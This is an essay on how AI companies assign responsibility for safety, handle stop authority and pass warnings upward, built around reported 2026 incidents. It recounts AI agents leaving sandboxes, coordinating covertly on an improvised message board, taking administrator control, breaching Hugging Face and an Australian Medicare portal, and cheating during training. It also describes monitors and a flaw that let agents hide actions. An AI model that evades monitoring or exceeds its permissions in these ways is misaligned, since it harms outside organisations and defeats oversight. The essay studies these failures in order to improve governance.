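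The team no longer answers to the managers who build the models, which arguably makes it more independent. But global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and an unfavourable finding makes that job harder. The team may also see less of the models. If so, Google will have given up some of the team's knowledge of the work without making the team much more independent. Whether this happens depends on whether the team keeps its access to unreleased models and its place in release decisions.

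### Resources that never arrived

Titles and reporting lines matter less if a team can't get the resources it needs to do its work. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power.

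Alignment researchers need computing power because they have to train and run models to find out how the models behave. If a team must ask a research manager for it each time, the manager can block its work by refusing, without disagreeing with the team about safety.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, when the company was growing quickly. If its capacity doubled each year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a twentieth after two. A promise like this needs a date, a named person who must deliver it, and someone outside the research department who checks that it is kept.

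### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's leaders used their authority to stop work several times in 2026. Most of these pauses affected either reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, or inference, which means running an existing model.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | Job by job, after individual assessments |
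| August | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | After two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold in mid-August |
| 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra, OpenAI's next model. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Astra was the first model the company labelled Critical.

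At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In mid-August, some Astra training and testing was under way in environments that met new, stricter standards, while many other jobs remained paused. This complied with the rule if OpenAI specified the safeguards before each job went ahead. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because the company wrote the standards while it was dealing with the model. A rule that named the required safeguards in advance would have been easier to enforce, though OpenAI may not have known in 2025 what they should be.

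The September pause followed an incident in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later cited the pause as a safety decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These pauses did stop valuable work, but they came after something had already gone wrong in public, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a safety researcher raises a concern before anything has gone wrong.

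GPT-6.1 Astra is more useful evidence because OpenAI held it back before release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning that it sometimes did things nobody had given it permission to do. The tests found a problem, and leadership gave up a planned launch because of it. In the terms used for Challenger, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to launch. We would learn more from knowing whether the advisory group recommended this decision and whether anyone senior argued against it. A single decision at a time of intense public attention can't show that the system works under ordinary commercial pressure.

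David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic that October, as summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that the ordinary pressure of moving from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its practices. Robinson had an unusually good view of the launches, but he is one person, and colleagues who stayed may disagree.

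### Who may stop a job and who may restart it

Since the summer, OpenAI has also given more people the power to stop work. Under the August rules, software monitors models that use tools and raises an alert when it detects signs of unauthorised access, data theft or an attempt to bypass safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that continuing was unsafe.

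Three teams at OpenAI share that duty. If none of them has a named person on call to make the decision, each may wait for the other two. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, if acting takes away a fifth of the benefit each person would get from solving a problem, a group of three leaves it alone about 9% of the time. OpenAI's teams can talk to one another, so their figure should be lower. But a research team loses more from a pause than a security team does, which gives it a reason to wait for another team to act.

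In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identifying number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the model. Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

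Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a job. OpenAI's August target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the teams then had another 30 minutes. If those limits still apply, the decision could take an hour, and Control Room would account for about 1% of the delay. OpenAI has published no figures on how often anyone uses the system or how many stops were mistaken. Those figures would show whether researchers feel free to stop a colleague's job.

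Restarting a training run needs stricter rules than stopping one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as those already used in the nuclear and aviation industries. Control Room now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The value of that requirement depends on who approves the cases. If the approver works for the manager whose run is waiting, the safety case may become a formality.

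The October restart relied largely on OpenAI's own evidence. The company had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service connecting those environments to the outside. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. This is a clear condition that an auditor could check.

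OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life and says decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Because review by the group is optional, someone has to decide which cases it sees, and that person has more influence over safety than the framework's description of the group suggests.

### Tests that reach other organisations

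Any test of a dangerous capability involves three jobs: setting it up, monitoring it, and taking responsibility for any damage. In 2026 some tests damaged organisations that had no part in them and didn't know they were happening.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that somebody had configured the evaluations wrongly. The fault therefore began with the set-up, for which people are responsible whatever the models then did. Anthropic made the disclosure more than three months after the earliest test, and only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The delay suggests that whoever was monitoring the tests either couldn't see what the models were reaching or didn't recognise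 that the targets were real. Anthropic did answer for the incidents publicly, without waiting for any of the three organisations to accuse it.

When an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, each company can assume that the other has checked the set-up. Under a rule like the one for nuclear operators, the developer would be responsible for what its model does in a test, even if a contractor built the test environment. The contract could then name one person at the developer to approve the set-up and one at the evaluator to watch the run, and give both the right to stop it.

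Outside evaluators can also find a hazard without being able to confirm that anyone has dealt with it. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A SUBSAFE auditor would have checked the repairs before treating the problem as closed.

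Software that many companies share has a similar ownership problem. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a free, widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no new version at the time. Companies that relied on Brotli therefore kept running the old one. The developers had met their responsibility by correcting the code, and the companies had no reason to act. The developers have since released updated versions.

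OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation needed somebody who could receive the message and act on it. OpenAI needed somebody to find these contacts, which is a lot of work and a job that barely existed a year earlier.

### Outside rules on who is responsible

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most specific rules on roles. Developers may sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. The code divides the work into four roles:

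- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the other three work, belongs to an internal auditor or an outside assessor.

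A company that follows this division counts as having met the commitment, although it may be able to meet it in another way. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, a requirement that would have helped the Superalignment team.

Glaese, OpenAI's joint head of research and safety, fits the code's description of an owner. The code recommends separating ownership from monitoring, so another executive would have to hold the monitoring role. OpenAI assigns European oversight to the board of its Irish company, but the framework's section on responsibility names no executive for monitoring. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

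California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, is less prescriptive. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they govern their safety processes and how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require an outside audit or specify who should make safety decisions, so a company that honestly describes a weak arrangement can comply. Publication may still help, because investors, journalists and employees can compare the description with what the company does.

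In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible and together would give a company most of what the Presidential Commission found missing at NASA. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company also normally pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid a finding that would end the contract.

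OpenAI cited the accord when it signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives the assessors access to what each assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. An assessor with access only to selected material may never hear a rumour about a different project that an employee could follow up.

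Apollo's terms protect its right to report what it finds, but OpenAI decides whether to act on its reports. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

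Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reported in December that they had not specified who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. They also suggested measuring capability mainly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. Without its own way to measure capability, an enforcer would depend on the companies for evidence, as the NRC depended on FirstEnergy.

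## How warnings travel inside AI companies

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Some OpenAI employees had known for more than six weeks that agents in training were doing things they weren't allowed to do. The company had people with the authority to stop the work, but even the leaders of its incident response didn't hear what the employees had seen.

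The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help check the main findings. It also had reasons to word the report carefully, since by the time of publication, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence and Alabama's had sent a subpoena.

### Three warnings in six weeks

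OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computer environments that limit what they can reach. Many of these agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. In May some of them began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board.

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. The team apparently didn't pass this on. WIRED asked why the employees who knew about the message board hadn't told the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI could, with hindsight, have responded earlier. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote on X that in early July "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms".

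On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to agents that were taking a cybersecurity test and using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff determined the test did not need to stop. In its own account, OpenAI said they "advised" this, which leaves it unclear who decided. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could hack, so agents probing a network could have looked to staff like a test going to plan.

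Late on 4 July the agents used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

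The people who led the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the incident as a break-in through a software flaw and repaired the flaw. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but they had no reason to watch for a new one. The agents started one on 8 July.

| Date | Who had the warning | What they did | Where it stopped |
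|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Noticed the message board and the internet access | Before it reached the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Traced the alert to a test and advised letting it run | At assessment, since they judged the activity tolerable |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw | At the decision to resume, which the leaders took without the earlier observations |

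OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July that someone had broken in, not from its own monitoring. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know this for a week.

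In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could" and acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated early signs of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. The stronger word seems right, because two groups had separately noticed the message board before the July outage.

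### What the pieces would have shown together

Each group had an explanation for its own piece of evidence. An agent in May might have been an oddity, the June activity belonged to a hacking test, and the July break-in used a flaw that OpenAI could fix. Some invented numbers show how much the picture changes when one person has all three pieces. Suppose there was at first only a 1% chance that agents were working together to get round their restrictions, and that each observation was five times as likely if they were. The odds start at 1 to 99. Then:

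- one observation makes them 5 to 99, or a 5% chance;
- three observations make them 125 to 99, or a 56% chance.

Someone who knows only one of these facts can reasonably carry on, but should stop on learning all three. The calculation treats the observations as independent, but they weren't entirely, because each involved the same service. Even so, two would have justified a phone call. A shared incident log might have been enough if the on-call staff had searched it for "message board" in June and found the May entry.

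Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the test a week later with the same weaknesses. Acting in May would probably have done more good, because a model in training can get better at misbehaving while a problem goes unreported. The research model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some of it.

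### A warning that executives answered

At least one warning reached OpenAI's executives. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two employees had e-mailed them months before the attack, worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The story, which also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, relies partly on messages the Times had seen.

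Executives read these employees' warning and replied to it, although the headline describes the employees as ignored. But the reply was about the schedule, so the employees couldn't tell from it whether anyone had considered the gap in monitoring, and they could dispute only the deadline.

The employees' concern turned out to be justified. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. It isn't clear whether the e-mails were about those tests. Journalists also have more reason to look for warnings that came true than for those that didn't, so one correct warning isn't enough to establish how well OpenAI's executives usually judge warnings.

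OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. Outside researchers described an experience similar to the employees'. They had found flaws that let them read OpenAI staff's internal communications, and said the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it had acted on such reports immediately.

### The new rules

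OpenAI responded by adding a procedure for misaligned models to its plan for safety incidents. The technical report introduces the procedure with the words "Changes made" but describes most of it in the future tense.

One part is a set of severity triggers, a list OpenAI is drawing up of model behaviours that staff must escalate, with a required response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The team that noticed the message board in May had seen some of both. With such a list, the team wouldn't have had to decide whether a few odd notes were worth bothering a security executive about.

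OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in responding to each kind of incident, because a misbehaving agent may call for expertise in security, safety, alignment and training at once. This makes it less likely that one team will handle an incident without knowing what another has seen. For someone to own the response, OpenAI would also have to name a person who calls the teams together and answers for the result.

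The company also intends to write down who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, tell outside organisations that they are affected, and approve a restart. If this list had existed in June, a named person would have had to decide that the test could continue. Someone would also have had to approve the decision to resume on 7 July, and might have asked what else people knew about the agents.

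OpenAI had already introduced its 30-minute limit for dismissing the most severe alerts. If staff don't dismiss such an alert as a false positive in that time, the test stops by default. OpenAI pages these staff at any hour, and they may also stop the test sooner. This rule could have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the on-call staff established that the activity was real but still asked whether the test needed to stop. Under the rule, they couldn't have dismissed the alert as a false positive.

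However, the rule might not have applied, because it covers the most severe alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. Somebody also has to decide which alerts count as most severe, and people will be tempted to avoid a label that automatically halts valuable work. NASA's managers had the same temptation when they assigned an "action" to the foam loss before Columbia's last flight instead of calling it an anomaly.

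A response within half an hour would have been fast enough in July. On 11 July the agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC and first ran their own commands on those servers at 16:07, more than eleven hours later. Faster agents would leave less time to respond, so OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Eventually it wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

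False alarms could make both the monitoring software and the people who respond to it ineffective. Suppose OpenAI monitors ten million runs a day and wrongly gives one in a million the most severe label. That would produce ten false pages a day. If each takes the full 30 minutes, three teams will spend five hours a day on them and will soon learn to dismiss alerts quickly. At one in ten million, there would be one false page a day, which staff on a rota could manage. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did search billions of runs when it looked back for earlier incidents.

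### How much evidence there is that the rules work

OpenAI's main evidence is a reconstruction. It found that if its current monitoring had been running in July, the software would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often stated in their written reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI made the assessment itself, and it had already used lessons from the incident to make the monitoring better at finding that kind of behaviour in past runs. The monitoring may work less well against a different kind of attack, or with a model that stops writing down its plans.

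The reconstruction also deals only with noticing the problem, not with acting on it. In June, a tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, much more than one day's notice, but people let the test continue. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The incident resembled what the team saw in May, but this time the warning reached the company's leadership and led to a pause. That is a large improvement, though by then everybody at OpenAI knew what such a sign could mean, and regulators and journalists were watching. New rules and fresh memories both push people to act, and we can't tell from one incident how much each contributed.

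OpenAI could test the rules more directly with drills. It could insert a convincing but harmless sign of misbehaviour into a training run on an ordinary weekend, without telling the staff on call, and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop the run. If the warning got through in all twenty of twenty drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of twenty successes in a row (0.86²⁰). But drills would quickly show if the warning was getting lost half the time.

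### The Medicare portal

A warning may also have to travel from one organisation to another. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's office heard about it three months later. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates below are in Australian time.

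| Period | Who had the warning | How long it waited |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Nobody had recorded it; the evidence was in OpenAI's logs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI's security team | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 11 September | An inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Almost 36 hours |
| 11 to 15 September | The agency's cybersecurity team | 4 days |
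| 15 to 19 September | Agency executives, the Australian Signals Directorate, and a minister's office | 4 days |

On 19 June someone asked the agent to research medical spending. It tried and failed to access unpublished data at one government institute, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI seems to have missed this at the time. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the company reviewed its old runs.

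The four weeks after that are harder to excuse than the eight before. OpenAI now knew that a government server would carry out instructions from anyone who found the same flaw, and the people running the server did not know this. OpenAI could have told the agency about the flaw before it finished working out everything its agent had done, although it may have wanted to confirm its findings and had many other organisations to contact.

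At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email said that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server and had used it to read internal files and settings, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. But the agency treated it as a public tip-off about a possible weakness. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, they began testing whether the weakness was real, although OpenAI had already said that its model had exploited it.

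The cybersecurity team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact "low". That same day, managers took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The technical response was fairly prompt once the team had confirmed the flaw, but the political response was slower. The agency's security chief planned to mention the matter to the minister's office on 17 September at what he called a "regular catchup", and the minister asked for an urgent meeting only then.

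The rating explains much of this. "Low" was a defensible rating of the damage to data, but the scale apparently had no place for what made the case unusual, that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone instructing it to. On 19 September a ministerial staffer texted the security chief to ask whether he had involved the country's AI Safety Institute. He replied that he had not, because his team had concentrated on checking the problem, limiting it and looking for further damage. That was a sensible priority for a cybersecurity team, and nobody had given him a reason to call the institute in the first week.

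The warning was with OpenAI for 83 of the 92 days between the break-in and the call to the prime minister's office, and with the Australian government for the other nine. Better procedures in Canberra would have shortened the delay by a week at most. OpenAI could have shortened it more by telephoning someone responsible for the portal and saying first that its agent had already been inside. American nuclear plants know whom to call when something goes wrong, because the NRC has a post that takes their calls day and night. No equivalent existed for an AI company that had to warn a foreign government about its own agent.

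### Testers who felt that something was off

The warnings before the Hugging Face attack were about events that somebody could look up in a log. Other warnings depend on judgement, and the people who raise them may have little evidence to show.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May it publicly acknowledged that the model had also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

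According to OpenAI's account, the new version did well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery before a launch. It relied on the favourable results and launched the new version despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

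The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. The trials partly measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery, which was the model's main fault, so the fault would have improved its results. The testers were the only safeguard it didn't distort, but they had only an impression to set against the product team's data.

Accounts differ on how clearly they objected. OpenAI's phrase, "slightly off", suggests a vague feeling among a few people. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the version too eager to please, and that the company released it because it did well on measures of use. Both accounts say that somebody raised the concern before the launch and that OpenAI went ahead, but they disagree on whether the decision makers heard "slightly off" or a specific description of the fault.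 A warning can weaken before it reaches the people who decide, as happened at NASA with McCormack's summary of the foam analysis.

OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions. Letting any tester's discomfort stop a launch would be unworkable, but a named group of testers could be allowed to hold a launch for a few days while somebody builds the missing test. In April 2025 a few days would have been enough to ask the model some leading questions and count how often it agreed.

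### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it for content about violence, but had not told the police.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that February that about a dozen employees had discussed the account. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged their managers to inform the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral but said the account had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also argued that reporting people too readily could harm their privacy and bring police to the homes of distressed young people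 who posed no danger.

Software flagged the account, people assessed it, and the warning reached someone with authority, who made a decision. Whether they decided well depends on the threshold and how they applied it. Requiring a threat to be "imminent" rules out slow dangers as well as false alarms. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had correctly foreseen an attack the following winter might still have had to conclude that the case didn't qualify.

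A lower threshold would mean more police reports about people who pose no danger. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that one in a thousand accounts banned for violent content belongs to somebody who will attack people. Reporting them all would mean 999 police inquiries about people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell for every real attacker. If human reviewers could narrow the reports to a tenth of the accounts and still catch nine-tenths of the attackers, about one report in 111 would be justified. Society may well accept that ratio to prevent a mass shooting, but that is a difficult decision for a company to make alone.

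The public has not seen the full messages, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were in June 2025. Accounts differ on how firmly the reviewers recommended a referral, and on whether leaders overruled them or applied the existing rule. No one can establish that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already been to the home over mental health concerns, and had at one point taken guns away and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw these visits, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

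OpenAI then loosened its criteria for reporting, so that a case could qualify without evidence of a target, a method or a planned time. It told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new rules, and Sam Altman later apologised to the town. OpenAI also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. Before that, an employee who persuaded the company to report an account would still have had to work out whom to call.

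### Going outside the chain of command

An employee whose warning has no effect may want to take it to the board, a regulator or the public. Until 2024 AI companies made this risky. In May that year Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI dropped the condition.

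In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know much more about the dangers of their models than governments do and have strong financial reasons not to share what they know. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

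They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop people criticising them over risks.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks openly, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

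The last principle is the most controversial. A company can object that an employee who sees only one part of a project may misjudge the danger, and that disclosed confidential details might help a competitor or an attacker. The signatories partly answered these objections by limiting the principle to cases without an adequate anonymous reporting route. A company could therefore avoid most public disclosures by building a route that employees trust.

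Some companies have since written such routes into their policies. In 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included a hotline for anonymous reports and banned retaliation. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously tell the responsible scaling officer if they thought the company was breaking the policy, and complaints about that officer would go to the board. The policy also ruled out agreements that would discourage people from publicly criticising Anthropic's safety. However, a company can change its own policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

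California turned part of this into law with SB 53, its statute on advanced AI, which protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company, much as it does in nuclear workers' cases.

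Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The company must update the person who reported at least monthly on its investigation and any action taken, and must inform its directors and officers of the reports at least every three months. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to follow up after its executives answered the two employees with a remark about the schedule, provided the employees had used the formal route and their concern was serious enough to qualify.

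The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who notices that a chatbot flatters users, or that test monitoring has a gap, may not be able to connect the problem to harm on that scale, so the law may not protect them. It also leaves out many people who might notice a danger, such as contractors and engineers whose work has nothing to do with risk.

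### Deadlines for telling the authorities

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These limits are much longer than those for American nuclear plants, which must report within hours, but AI companies previously had no such deadline in California.

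The attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack physically hurt nobody. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A legal dispute over whether the attack met these conditions could last longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident.

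A similar gap exists in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage. Companies often test their most capable models for months before release, with some safeguards switched off, so the duty may not apply when it would be most useful.

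As with the nuclear deadlines, the time limit starts only when somebody discovers the incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after connecting the two, and no reporting law would have made it do so sooner. In the Medicare case, however, a 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. Under SB 53, that report would have gone to an office in California, and someone there would still have had to tell the Australians.

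None of these routes would have been an obvious choice for the team that noticed the message board in May. Hotlines and whistleblower laws serve people who believe their company is doing something wrong or dangerous. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, this team had seen an agent do something odd, and no superior was refusing to listen. It needed an ordinary form, a named person to send it to, and a reason to think a strange note in a software store was worth ten minutes of that person's time.

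## Which lessons carry over to AI safety teams, and which do not

Nuclear plants have for decades used the kind of form and named receiver that OpenAI's team lacked in May. But a remedy that works in one industry can depend on conditions that another doesn't have. The table lists the conditions that made each of five lessons work elsewhere, and whether AI companies have them.

| Lesson | What made it work | Do AI companies have this? | Verdict |
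|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner for each hazard | The owner could see the evidence, had the power to act and had to produce something by a date | Partly. Some name risk owners, but the hazards change with every model | Carries over, with more frequent reviews |
| Independent stop authority | Staff could check facts against an agreed limit, and the project didn't control their careers | Mostly not. Companies write their own limits and can change them | Carries over in part |
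| Command settled beforehand | People could foresee the conflict and rehearse it | Largely. A company controls its own computers | Carries over |
| Timed escalation with closure | People had time to respond before the harm occurred | For slow dangers, yes. Agents may act too fast | Carries over if software stops the fast cases first |
| Protected reporting | The receiver couldn't punish anyone, and the lesson reached the whole industry | Not yet. No neutral body receives the reports | Needs an institution that no company can build alone |

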